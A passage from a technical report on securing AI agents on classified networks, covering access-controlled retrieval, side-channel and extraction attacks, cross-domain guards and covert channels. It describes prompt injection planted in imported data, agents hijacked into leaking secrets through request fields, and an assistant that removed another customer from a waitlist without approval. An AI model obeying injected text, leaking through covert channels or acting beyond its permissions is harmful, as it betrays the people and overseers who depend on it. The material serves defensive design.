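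Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each. People approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, 32.5% when they saw the user's instructions and a full log, and 24.2% when the display also connected the earlier steps to the proposed action. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. The two more detailed displays took about twice as long to read as the conventional prompt, and people using them also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

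These results favour asking the officer to approve the logistics summary once, when the draft is finished. The screen could show the text, the recipients and the label of every source. Asking for approval of each database search would use up the officer's attention before the decision that matters most.

### The 2026 joint guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives official advice on these questions. The directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

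The agencies recommend limiting an agent's rights to only the resources, operations and period its task needs. Its credentials should expire when the job ends, and it should lose any extra rights for a sub-task as soon as that sub-task ends. A central policy service should check every request, because a decision made when the agent starts may be out of date by the time it acts. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and high-impact actions should require just-in-time credentials.

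The agencies also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They suggest requiring approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of a network. This would produce far fewer requests than asking about every tool call.

In one hypothetical case, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments.

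In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the guidance to an incident reported by ABC News. An AI assistant reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo the removal. A rule allowing the agent to change only the user's own bookings would have protected the other customer.

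The guidance leaves builders to work out the minimum rights for each task, and many of the errors in the generated policies occur at this step. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May, the same day the War Department announced its agreements to put commercial AI on classified networks. The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice is not binding, but it would probably rule out using an agent to summarise secret fuel stocks.

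## Retrieval for users with different clearances and compartments

Every stock record has fields for the unit and the date, so a rule can limit a stock search to one brigade and one week. A question about port X, however, requires searching free text, and the most relevant paragraph may be in a file the analyst is not allowed to read. Agents usually handle such questions with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a document collection and gives the model the results along with the question.

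### How retrieval works

1. A program splits each document into chunks, often a few hundred words long.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Chunks about similar things get vectors that are close together.
3. An index stores the vectors. Many indexes link each vector to its neighbours, so a search can move towards the closest ones without checking them all.
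4. The embedding model turns the question into a vector as well, and the index returns the *k* nearest chunks. A typical *k* is five or ten.
5. The program puts those chunks into the context window with the question.
6. The model writes an answer. An agent may then search again with a new question.

The program has to label each chunk in step 1 because the later steps don't use the marked document. A chunk that spans a secret paragraph and an unclassified one needs the join of their labels.

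Embeddings represent what a chunk is about, not who may read it. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, therefore add a permission test. For a question *q* and a user *u*, the search may return a chunk *d* only if

relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit,

where θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy. They tried this on 300 documents from three invented business units. Without the permission test, 98–100% of questions about another unit's documents returned at least one forbidden document. With the test, none did. They also tried 90 prompt injections. Between 62% and 80% of these retrieved forbidden documents without the test, and again none did with it. The wording of a prompt made no difference because the check ran before the model received any text. The guarantee depends on correct labels, and it does not cover side channels such as timing.

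An agent that follows references from one document to another needs the same check at each step. Otherwise, a port report that Ben is allowed to read could lead his agent to a source file that he isn't. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a design called Retrieval Pivot that repeats the check at each step between linked records.

### Ten results, three of them readable

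An agency can build a separate index for each label and search only the indexes the user may read. Alternatively, it can keep one shared index and either restrict the search to permitted chunks or search everything and discard the forbidden chunks afterwards.

Suppose Ben asks about port X and *k* is ten. In a shared index, seven of the ten nearest chunks come from top secret source files. Ben may read only the chunks ranked 2nd, 5th and 9th.

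| Design | What the model receives | What the number of results reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | The ten best chunks Ben may read | Nothing about hidden files |
| One index, filtered before the search | The ten best chunks Ben may read | Nothing about hidden files |
| One index, filtered after the search | The chunks ranked 2nd, 5th and 9th | Seven hidden chunks closely match the question |

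Filtering after the top ten chunks are retrieved leaves out lower-ranked chunks that the user is allowed to read, and one of them might contain the tanker's arrival date. The context window contains no sign of these chunks, so the model may present a partial answer as complete.

The usual remedy is to fetch more than ten candidates. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate how many more with an inflation factor:

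λ = ⌈chunks in the index ÷ chunks in it that the user may read⌉.

If Ben may read 3 chunks in every 10, λ is 4, and a search for 40 candidates should find about 12 readable ones. If he may read only 1 chunk in 500, the search needs 5,000 candidates. The estimate assumes that readable chunks are spread evenly through the index. Files on a sensitive port are probably more restricted than average, so searches for the most important questions would need more candidates than estimated.

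Arceo and Narsing measured how well a search works when it retrieves too few chunks before filtering out the forbidden ones. Their program fetched five times as many chunks as it needed, then filtered them. No forbidden text got through, but the search became almost useless as the index grew. It found all of the five best permitted results with 100 chunks in the index, 10% of them with 1,000, and 0.2% with 50,000.

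Filtering before or during the search avoids this loss if the database supports it. But if the search can visit only permitted vectors, the remaining links may not connect them all. Specialised indexes add extra links to prevent this.

Studies seem to disagree on whether filtering after retrieval is safe. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which this approach exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of basic queries, whereas Arceo and Narsing recorded no leaks. The two studies may define exposure differently. With this approach, forbidden chunks leave the database and stay in the program's memory until it discards them. That may not matter if the user never sees them, but a debugging log could keep a copy.

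### Hidden documents that affect visible results

If Ben knows that a search normally returns ten results, he can infer from a list of three that something is missing. He can then try narrower questions, such as one that names a particular ship, and see when the list gets shorter. A message such as "seven results withheld" makes this even easier.

Rankings can also reveal hidden files. Büttcher and Clarke (2005), in *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments*, set a strict standard: no aspect of a result, including its order, should depend on files the user cannot read. Ordinary keyword search fails this standard when it ranks first and filters later. It gives rare words more weight, typically by a factor such as

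1 + log(N ÷ (n + 1)),

where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. If both counts include hidden documents, the score of Ben's own file depends on how many hidden files use the same codeword.

Wang, Grubbs and colleagues, in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*, showed that this works on live services, including GitHub, where they could estimate how many private documents contained a given term. They thought hiding the scores but keeping the order of the results would probably not be enough. They suggested calculating word frequencies from public text, so that private files don't affect them.

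In later work, Espiritu and Cash (*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, 2026) built a PostgreSQL database of a million patients, in which each doctor could see only one clinic's records. For some queries, the database finds matching rows first and checks permissions second, so it takes slightly longer when a hidden row matches. Using only response times, an attacker with one doctor's account recovered 99.99% of the patients' nine-digit identity numbers in about two and a half hours. This took 40 million queries, which a monitoring system should notice. Finding a single number takes only about 30 yes-or-no tests, which would be much harder to spot. Espiritu and Cash also used relevance scores in Elasticsearch, a text search system, to recover hidden words and, in some configurations, approximate passages.

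Sorting the index by clinic first and rewriting the access rule so that the database could use that order closed the timing leak. The attacker's guesses then did no better than chance. This fix suits a rule that matches one value, such as a clinic number, but may not suit one that requires several compartments and a current need to know.

### Separate stores or one labelled index

In *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, a Federal News Network commentary, Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions argues that separate stores duplicate data, lose context and are complicated to run. He prefers a single index in which every chunk has a classification, compartments and an access list, with a strong filter on those attributes.

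*HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) reports that a separate index for each role took 27 times as much storage as one shared index, because many documents were open to several roles. Its mixed design copies only some documents. It answered queries up to six times faster than filtering a shared index and used 1.4 times as much storage as that index. In tests where each query came from a single role, the best design from Han and colleagues was roughly 9 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee.

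These figures come from business roles, which follow a different rule from compartments. In both studies, a person with two roles may read anything that either role may read, but a report labelled {SHIPS, RADAR} is open only to someone who holds both compartments. An agency could build one index for each label in use. A query would search every index whose label the user's clearance dominates, then merge the results. Each document would need only one copy, so the 27-fold figure would not apply within a network. Links between documents would also survive for anyone cleared to read both. A user with many compartments would have to search many small indexes, but Han and colleagues found that scanning a small group is faster than using a linked index.

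The stronger argument for separate indexes is that they limit how much one error exposes. A fault in the filter or a stolen administrator account can expose everything in a shared index, whereas with separate indexes the same fault exposes only the stores that the faulty program can reach. A wrong label exposes a document in either design, and *Protection Is Not One Event* warns that leaks quickly return when labels are imperfect.

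The side-channel results are also a reason to use separate stores wherever the existence of a document is secret. A reasonable compromise is to give special access programmes and the most sensitive compartments their own stores, with separate credentials, and to use a labelled index for release markings and ordinary need-to-know limits. The agency would then accept some risk that users could infer information about the less sensitive material in return for better search.

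### Labels on embeddings, caches, memory and shared summaries

An embedding needs the same label as its chunk, even though it looks like meaningless numbers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research that reconstructed most of the original text from embeddings, and concludes that anyone who can read the vector store can read the documents. The vector for a question needs the question's label, since the question may itself be classified.

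Encrypting the vectors helps only partly. In *More Than You Expect!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) studied encrypted search systems that still reveal which records a query retrieves. Records that often appear together in results tend to concern the same subject, and they used this to infer the categories of records and queries without decrypting anything. On a classified network, an administrator who could see only these patterns might still learn that one office had begun to study a particular port.

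Cached answers can leak information because the system reuses them without a new search. Suppose Ana asks about port X and the system stores the answer to save computing time. If Ben later asks a similar question, he may get Ana's answer, including facts from the top secret source file. The system must label the stored answer with the join of its sources' labels and compare that label with Ben's clearance before reusing the answer.

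Conversation memory needs a further check because access can change. If Ana leaves the SHIPS compartment on Tuesday, her conversation from Monday still contains the port report. Arceo and Narsing recommend storing each group's conversations separately and checking permissions again at every turn. A classified network would have to separate conversations by user or label, because two people in one office may have access to different compartments.

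A shared summary has several readers. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose that an assistant should use only material that everyone involved in an interaction may read. If Ana asks for help with a reply to Ben, the search should return only chunks that both may read. This extends the intersection rule for credentials to the recipients.

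Bhatt and colleagues' design lets Ana consent to an exception when she reviews the draft. An agency would have to remove that option for classified material, because Ana has no authority to release a top secret fact to Ben. The researchers also show that Ana could approve a draft without noticing a secret encoded in an innocent-looking sentence. Checking the sources before the model writes anything avoids relying on her to spot the secret.

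### Models trained on mixed data

Fine-tuning (further training on an organisation's own documents) stores information in the model's weights, where the index filters do not apply. According to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate from a model's general abilities without damaging the model. The weights must therefore carry the join of the labels on all the training documents.

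Bhatt and colleagues state the same rule in terms of access, saying that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document used to fine-tune it. Under this rule, neither Ana nor Ben could use a model fine-tuned on all four documents from the earlier example, just as neither could read a summary of them. Both could use a model fine-tuned on only the shipping register and the port report. Adding the source file would improve the model for Ana but exclude Ben.

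Choosing the best combination of documents and users is computationally hard, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut based on existing access lists. For each list, a program finds all the documents open to everyone on it, then adds anyone else who may read all those documents. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on company data. The method suits organisations where a few access lists cover many documents, but it would produce less useful models in an agency with many small compartments.

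Training a separate model for every set of compartments would be as impractical as building a separate network for each. *SecureLLM* (2024) instead proposes one fine-tuning for each body of data and combines only those the user may access. Ben's model would combine the SHIPS and RADAR fine-tunings. It could not leak data from a third compartment because no part of it would have been trained on that data. Questions that need both SHIPS and RADAR are difficult because the combined model has to join facts that never appeared together in training.

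*DOMBA* (2024) trains two models on documents from different access levels and combines their word predictions, so text that only one model has learned is unlikely to appear. This makes leaks less likely, whereas SecureLLM leaves out the restricted training altogether. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) proposes dividing either the retrieval system or the model by NATO clearance level. A divided model would be safe only if the parts all users share had never been trained on restricted documents.

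### Models that decide what to disclose

Some designs give the model everything and rely on it to withhold what the user is not allowed to see. *Contextual Candour* (2026) tested this on GRADIENT, a dataset in which the model's context mixes information of different sensitivity and the right answer depends on the user's role.

| Method | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B with the policy in its prompt | 46.52% |
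| The same model, with a second pass to filter its answers | 33.81% |
| The same model, with GPT-5.1 as the filter | 10.42% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B trained by reinforcement learning to follow the policy | 6.28% |

Training and a stronger filter both made a large difference, but the leakage rate was still 6.28%. If that rate applied to an analyst's work, about three of every 50 questions of this kind would produce answers with forbidden information. Some leakage might be acceptable in an office that wants to limit the spread of salary information, but this is far too much for a compartment. These methods make more sense as an additional layer after a permission filter has removed everything the user is not cleared to read. They could then help enforce need to know, for example by leaving out a colleague's medical details that the question does not require.

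### Extracting documents through repeated questions

An attacker can also copy a document collection by asking questions. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six such attacks and four defences on medical conversations, company emails, a novel series and an encyclopedia. It measured how much of what each attack retrieved was new, since repeated results waste the attacker's queries.

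The best attack scored 60.9% with no defence. A filter that dropped weak matches cut this to 24.0%. The same filter did not stop IKEA, an attack that asks ordinary-looking questions. IKEA scored 24.5% without the filter and 31.3% with it. It also got past a language model that screened questions for signs of theft. A stricter match threshold stopped nearly all the attacks but also removed many results that honest users needed.

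A newer attack, described in *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026), recovered far more, extracting up to 96.9% of a private collection within a fixed number of queries. It recovered between 50.7% and 96.3% from targets that screened both questions and answers.

These attacks recovered documents that the system would retrieve for any user, so none of them had to defeat a permission filter. With a correct filter, an attacker who controls Ben's agent could extract only what Ben may read. On a network where everyone has a high clearance, that may still be a very large collection, and most of it has nothing to do with Ben's work. Limiting how many different documents an agent may retrieve for one task would therefore help even when every label is right.

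An attacker can cause harm just by learning whether a collection contains a particular document. For example, an agency that holds a foreign ministry's draft letter probably has a source in the ministry. Naseh, Peng and Suri (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested for a document with 30 natural questions that the system could answer only if it held that document, at a cost of less than $0.02 per document. Simple detectors flagged earlier attacks up to 76 times as often as this one. Screening for suspicious wording offers much less protection than a filter that runs before the search, which should block this test because a document that never reaches the model cannot improve its answers.

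### Facts that become classified when combined

A permission filter checks each document separately, so it misses aggregation, the problem the compilation rule addresses. If the reports on the tanker, the guard change and the crew's cancelled leave are all unclassified, the filter passes all three, although together they may reveal the shipment. Embedding search makes such combinations more likely because it brings together related reports that different offices wrote for different purposes.

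Sometimes the number of records retrieved matters more than the connections between them. A complete staff directory shows the size and structure of a secret unit, even though each entry shows only where one person works. Limiting how many entries each user may retrieve addresses this fairly well, provided the limit covers all of the user's agents over a long enough period.

Connections between facts are harder to control. An analyst who reads 20 reports a day might never see all three facts about the tanker in the same week, but an agent can read 1,000 reports in one session. Those reports contain more than 166 million possible groups of three. A classification office couldn't review them all, so it can prohibit only the combinations it already suspects are sensitive.

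A system can enforce such prohibitions by keeping a history of what each user has read. The best-known model is the Chinese Wall policy, which David Brewer and Michael Nash published in 1989 for firms that advise competing companies. A consultant may start with any bank's files, but after reading one bank's files may not open those of a competitor. A similar rule for aggregation would work as follows. Let *H* be the set of facts a user has already retrieved, and let *F* be a forbidden combination. The system refuses a new fact *d* if

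*F* ⊆ *H* ∪ {*d*}.

If Ben's agent has already retrieved the tanker's arrival and the cancelled leave, the system refuses the guard change.

This rule requires a history of the facts a user has seen, but a retrieval system normally records documents. The guard change might appear in ten reports, and someone has to tag them all. The history also has to cover every agent Ben uses, and it still cannot stop Ben and a colleague from reading different parts and sharing what they learn. A refusal also reveals information, because it suggests that the missing fact matters. The list of forbidden combinations may itself be classified, since it shows which facts reveal the shipment. If so, the unclassified network, which needs the list most, could not store it.

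Combining facts is also an intelligence analyst's job. On a secret network, the system could let the agent read all three reports and then raise the label on the draft. On an unclassified network, the system would have to keep the third report out of the context window, because a summary of all three would be classified as soon as it was written. A limit on the number of documents per task would work on any network and does not require a secret list. It would stop an agent from collecting a whole directory, but an agent needs only three reports to infer the shipment.

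## Cross-domain solutions: moving data between networks

A search filter works within one network, but the documents about port X may be stored on several. For example, the shipping register might be on NIPRNet, the port report on SIPRNet and the source file on JWICS. An analyst who wants to compare them, or to send an unclassified notice to shipping companies, needs an approved way to move information between security domains.

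Cross-domain solutions move data between networks. They are among the few places where data can leave a classified network, which makes them attractive to attackers. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US defence department briefing (Adam, 2024), lists supply-chain attacks, malicious insiders and accidental release among the dangers.

### Access, transfer and multilevel solutions

An access solution lets someone on a higher network operate a computer on a lower one. For example, a SIPRNet user's keystrokes and mouse movements travel down to a NIPRNet desktop, and a picture of that desktop travels back up. No files move, so a malicious attachment on NIPRNet stays there. According to Adam, agencies have deployed more access solutions than any other kind of cross-domain solution.

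The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) defines an access solution as one that involves no transfer between domains. That description is fair when a person is typing, but less so for an agent. An agent could type an entire report into the other domain as fast as the link accepts input, and the text it reads on the screen can contain a prompt injection. An agency that gives an agent an access solution should probably treat that solution as a two-way transfer link.

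A transfer solution moves the data itself, in one direction or both, and filters it on the way. It can connect people, machines or a mix of the two. The filtering device is often called a guard.

A multilevel solution, usually a database or file store, holds documents with different labels in one place and shows each user only the documents they may read. Builders usually combine it with a transfer solution that can change a document's label, which is called regrading. In Bell's terms, a program that lowers labels is a trusted subject, so it needs closer examination than the rest of the store.

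### Sending a file from SIPRNet to NIPRNet

Suppose Ana has read the port report and writes a one-page notice warning merchant ships about congestion. She believes the notice is unclassified and submits it for transfer to NIPRNet. Details vary by product, but a typical sequence runs as follows.

1. The guard breaks the network connection. One part receives the file, ends the connection from SIPRNet and passes on only the contents. Another part opens a new connection to NIPRNet. Nexor's *Secure Delivery of a Payload* calls these parts the catcher and the thrower. No network packet travels the whole way, so an attacker cannot use a flaw in the network protocol to reach straight across.
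2. The guard checks the format. The file must be of an approved type and follow that type's specification. If the policy requires a digital signature from Ana, the guard checks it now, because the next step changes the file.
3. Software rebuilds the file. Everfox, which sells such software, explains that it extracts a description of the contents, discards the original and builds a new file from the description. Anything the description omits stays behind, which can include comments and tracked changes.
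4. The guard compares the file's marking with the highest label that NIPRNet may hold. A notice marked SECRET goes no further.
5. The guard searches the text for forbidden words, such as codewords and classification markings.
6. A person reads the notice. The Department of Defense calls this reliable human review and requires a reviewer who knows the subject.
7. The file crosses a data diode, which is hardware that carries data in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of a fibre and a detector at the other, so nothing can come back.
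8. The guard records the transfer and releases the notice to NIPRNet.

A file that fails a check should be held securely until someone decides what to do with it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) sets this rule for manual exports, such as files carried on removable media. Its guidelines call for checking protective markings on every such export. Exports from secret and top secret systems need further assurance, such as a valid digital signature and a keyword search of all text.

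Most of these steps check the file's form, and only the reviewer considers its meaning. Suppose the notice tells ships to expect delays at berth 4 on Thursday night, and the secret port report is the only source for that date. The file has a valid format, an unclassified marking and no codewords, so it passes every automatic check. Logiq, a British company, says that a technically clean export may still contain material the sender has no authority to release.

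An agent makes this kind of error more likely because it drafts from a context window that contains the secret report. With label tracking, the agent's program would give the draft the join of its sources' labels, so the guard would receive a file marked secret and stop it at step 4. Someone would then have to lower the label deliberately. If the agent chose the marking itself, the guard would rely on the language model's guess.

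Where no link exists between networks, people carry data across on discs and drives. The Department of Defense allows only designated personnel to do this, with approval from the official responsible for the system or from an alternate at the rank of colonel or equivalent. Adam cites spills and malware from removable media as one reason to install a cross-domain solution instead.

### Bringing the shipping register up to SIPRNet

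The Bell-LaPadula rules allow information to move up, so an import raises fewer concerns about secrecy. The danger is malicious content, such as code in a file from NIPRNet that could take over the computer that opens it. Many of the same steps apply, but their purpose is mainly to block such content rather than to prevent leaks.

The protocol break now protects SIPRNet from attacks on its network software. The format check rejects files that break their specification, since attackers often use malformed files to exploit flaws in the program that reads them. Rebuilding the file becomes the main defence. Everfox, which sells rebuilding software, argues that this works better than scanning for known malware because it also removes new attacks. That claim depends on the hostile file not compromising the rebuilding software itself.

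Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed that weakness in its pattern for safely importing data. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* summarises the idea as "transform and verify". Software first converts the complicated file into a simpler form, and a separate device then checks that the result has that form. Even if a malicious file takes over the converter, the converter's output still has to pass the check. Glasswall's product uses a programmable chip as the verifier, which does much less than a program that reads every feature of a PDF.

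The label check makes sure the register enters SIPRNet with the right marking, while searching it for codewords has little purpose. A person may still look at unusual files, but reading everything would be pointless because a reader can't see most malicious code. A diode pointing upwards lets the register in and leaves any malware that got through with no return path along that link.

None of these checks is designed to stop prompt injection. Suppose the remarks column of the register contains an instruction for any AI system that reads it to add a false arrival date to its report. The instruction is ordinary text in an ordinary field, so it remains in the rebuilt file. Imported text should therefore carry a low integrity label, as under Biba's low-water-mark policy.

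An agent can also undo the separation of imports from exports. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) shows the two as separate flows, each made one-way by hardware. If a single agent reads from the import path and submits files to the export path, its context window reconnects them. Untrusted text that arrives through the import path can then lead the agent to request an export. Using separate agents for imports and exports would restore some of the separation, as long as they do not pass free text to each other.

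### British, Australian and New Zealand guidance

British guidance changed in 2026 with the NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture*, which asks organisations to work out which data flows they need and what could go wrong in each. It rejects the idea that cross-domain security comes from a single appliance between two networks, and assumes that attackers can exploit flaws unknown to the supplier and link several attacks together.

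Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the recommended design as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones. The design covers both documents and calls to services in other environments, so it fits agents better than rules for occasional file imports. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reports that six new principles replace the older set for new systems and that the NCSC has promised template patterns. The NCSC is retiring its original import and export patterns, including the one behind Glasswall's product. A British agency designing a cross-domain link for agents can use the new principles now but may have to wait for the templates.

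New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, says that users must be held accountable for the data they transfer. If Ana's agent submits the notice, Ana is the obvious person to hold accountable, but she may never have seen the file. The Australian guidelines refer to "people and services" that the chief information security officer has verified and authorised. An agent could perhaps qualify as a service, but someone would still have to decide what verification means for a program whose behaviour depends on what it has just read.

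### How a guard differs from a firewall

A firewall also sits between two networks and blocks some traffic, but it normally connects networks at the same level. According to Adam, a firewall closes connections that are normally open, whereas a cross-domain solution opens connections that are normally closed.

A firewall that permits web traffic from Ana's computer to a server mostly inspects packets and may forward them unchanged, so almost any file can travel over that connection. A guard forwards no packets. It allows only a few services, such as email, messages and file transfer, filters the content of each, and can change a file's label. It runs on a specially hardened computer and must pass government testing, whereas a firewall needs only commercial testing.

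An agent's builder can still use a firewall to stop the agent from contacting other servers on the same network, but the firewall cannot determine whether a paragraph may leave SIPRNet.

### Raise the Bar

Raise the Bar is the National Security Agency's programme for making cross-domain solutions more secure. The NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes the programme as covering their design, development, assessment and use. It applies to every solution that protects US classified information and to those on sale for export. Adam says the office updates the requirements each year to account for new threats and newly discovered flaws. The detailed documents are behind a government login, so only the general principles are public.

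*Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, by Owl Cyber Defense, a maker of these products, gives two of these principles. Developers must build each filtering function independently, and data must not be able to bypass the filters.

Independence matters because of how errors combine. Suppose one filter misses 1 dangerous file in 100, and so does another. If their errors are unrelated, a file gets past both about once in 10,000 attempts:

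1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

If two filters use the same faulty code to open PDFs, a file that exploits the fault may pass both, and the second filter adds almost no protection. Two copies of one language model checking an agent's exports would have the same weakness. Two models from different companies might also have it if the same misleading wording fools both.

The Department of Defense applies similar reasoning to links in a series. It recommends considering one product between unclassified and secret networks and a different one between secret and top secret, so that a single flaw does not open the whole route. It also prohibits cascading, in which information flows down through more levels than a system is approved to handle without a separate device enforcing the policy at each transfer. Agents could do this by accident, for example if a top secret agent passes a summary to a secret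 agent, which passes a shorter one to an unclassified agent. A properly configured guard has to check both transfers.

These requirements delay new products. Adam estimates that building a new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. AFRL's *X-ARBITOR* describes months of laboratory testing before one Air Force product joined the national list of approved solutions. Most agencies that want to connect agents will therefore have to adapt products designed for other kinds of traffic.

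### The August 2026 transfer rules

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the current American instruction, CJCSI 6211.02E, in August 2026. It requires transfers between domains to use products on the national baseline list. It also puts shared services ahead of point-to-point links, so an organisation should use a service that many others use before installing its own device. Both requirements continue the 2015 policy.

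Shared services already exist in the cloud. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) offers one that moves data between software development environments at impact levels 5 and 6. ExecutiveGov's *Army CIO Issues Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* reports that the Army put requests for cloud-based transfer under a single committee in January 2025. A shared service needs fewer devices and specialists to maintain them, but it concentrates traffic, so one fault or attack can affect many organisations.

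The preference for shared services benefits agents that send simple, familiar data. Under the Department of Defense policy, a new customer needs no further approval if the service's existing authorisation and configuration don't need to change. That authorisation covers particular data types, filters and directions of flow. An agent that sends messages in an existing format could therefore join fairly easily, while one that sends paragraphs of new text would probably need different filters and another decision about the risk.

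CJCSI 6211.02E also lets officials authorise zero trust with data-level protection as an alternative to the usual guard. In a typical design, each file is encrypted and carries a label and access rules that stay with it. When Ben opens the port report, a policy service checks his identity, clearance, compartments and device before releasing the key. An encrypted secret file could then pass over a lower network without becoming readable there.

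This would suit documents that many people need on different networks, and the key service could apply the intersection rule to Ben and his agent together. But the protection ends when the agent decrypts the report and puts its text in the context window. Whatever the agent writes next is a new document without a key or a reliable label, so this approach depends on tracking labels inside the agent. A stolen key or a mistake in the policy service could also expose files that separate cables would have kept apart.

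### What a search request reveals

Suppose an agent on SIPRNet needs the latest tanker arrivals, and the best source is a commercial website that it can reach only through NIPRNet. The agent sends the request "tankers due at port X, berth 4, 3–5 March" down to NIPRNet. Even if every word is unclassified, the request is a transfer from high to low and needs the same checks as a file.

An analyst can search vaguely to hide what they are looking for, but an agent tends to write the most precise query it can because precise queries get better results. It may also send dozens in a row, each shaped by the secret documents it has just read. The website's operator could learn more from the sequence than from any single request, and even a sudden increase in traffic may suggest that something has happened.

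Fixed formats make a request much easier to check. A guard can compare a port code with a list, confirm that a date is valid and reject everything else. These checks don't work on free text, because the same secret can be worded in many ways. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019) lists fixed-format messages between government and military systems among the typical uses of a cross-domain solution.

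Even a fixed form can carry hidden information if a prompt injection has taken control of the agent. Suppose the form offers 1,000 ports and 52 weeks. There are 52,000 possible requests, so each can carry up to

log₂ 52,000 ≈ 15.7 bits.

Twenty requests could carry about 313 bits, enough for a 39-character message at 8 bits per character. This is a covert channel in which every request would look valid. A 1,000-character free-text box is far worse, since a single request could carry up to 8,000 bits.

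A request form with coarser options reveals less. If it offers only 10 regions and 12 months, each request carries at most about 7 bits, and the agent can pick out port X after the data arrives. Sending requests at fixed times, whether or not anyone needs the data, would hide sudden bursts of interest. Both measures retrieve more data than the task requires, but that is usually better than revealing the target.

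Human review of every request would quickly become impractical. Steelwise's *What NCSC said this month* quotes the NCSC's warning that, with AI agents, "actions occur faster than humans can review them". If a careful check takes three minutes, an agent that sends one request a minute would keep three reviewers fully occupied, and 100 such agents would need 300. The reviewers would probably also become less careful over a shift, as Anthropic's testers did over a session.

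### Arranging agents across networks

A single agent should not have accounts on both SIPRNet and NIPRNet. Its context window would hold material from both, and it could write secret text into an unclassified mailbox without the text passing through a guard. Three other arrangements keep a boundary between the networks.

| Arrangement | What goes down | Suitable work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
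| Copy low data up and search it there | Nothing | Registers, news archives, published documents | Copies go out of date |
| Send fixed-format requests | A few checked fields | Live data, such as ship positions | Requests still show some interest |
| Run one agent on each network | A task that a person or guard has checked | Open-ended research | Slow with a person, risky with free text |

Copying data up gives the strongest protection for searches. The agent searches a local copy of the register, so the website never receives the query. The link can be a single upward diode, so a hijacked agent has no downward path to misuse. Agencies already do something similar. The Australian Signals Directorate lists bulk imports of operational data into classified networks as a typical use of cross-domain solutions. The agency should copy widely, because importing only the records for port X would reveal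 the same interest as a search. It also has to store the copies and accept that some will be out of date. A register copied every night is fine for studying last month's traffic but may miss a tanker that docked this morning.

Fixed-format requests can fill that gap. They need a path in each direction, and the downward guard should limit both how many requests an agent can send and what each field may contain. This works only for questions that builders can predict. When an agent needs to ask something else, there will be pressure to add a comment box, which would bring back most of the problems of free text.

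Running one agent on each network allows more flexible research. Ana could ask the NIPRNet agent for a general survey of shipping in the region, then have the SIPRNet agent compare it with the port report. The NIPRNet agent has no classified information to reveal, even if malicious text on a web page hijacks it. Its survey passes through the import checks on its way to SIPRNet, where the agent treats it as untrusted text.

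If the SIPRNet agent sends the other agent a follow-up question in free text, it may disclose what it has read, and the guard has to check free text again. Ana can instead read the proposed question and type her own version on NIPRNet through an access solution. This is slow, but she can make the question vaguer, and a named person is accountable for what moves to the lower network. For routine follow-ups, the agents could use a fixed form.

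Investigators will need to see both halves of such a job. The Australian list of uses also includes central audit systems that collect records from environments with different classifications. The NIPRNet agent's logs can go up to SIPRNet, where an investigator can match them with the SIPRNet agent's logs. Sending the SIPRNet logs down to NIPRNet would disclose the secret half of the job.

For most intelligence work, it makes sense to start with copied data, add fixed forms for the few sources that must be current, and leave unusual questions to a person. This also makes better use of reviewers, who still need to know the subject and read finished products such as Ana's notice, because these go down as free text. Spending three minutes on a review is reasonable for a notice that many people will use, but not for one search among hundreds.

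## Using AI to decide how information is classified

Guards, search filters and label trackers all rely on markings already on the data. People now assign most of these markings. Agents that write summaries produce many new documents that need markings, and the Department of Defense plans to test software that helps assign them.

### Original and derivative classification

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. Under the executive order, only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other designated officials may make it. Bass, Albanese and Zampieri explain in *DISC* that security classification guides set out the details of these decisions. For example, a guide might list the closure dates of naval berths as secret for ten years and the number of berths as unclassified.

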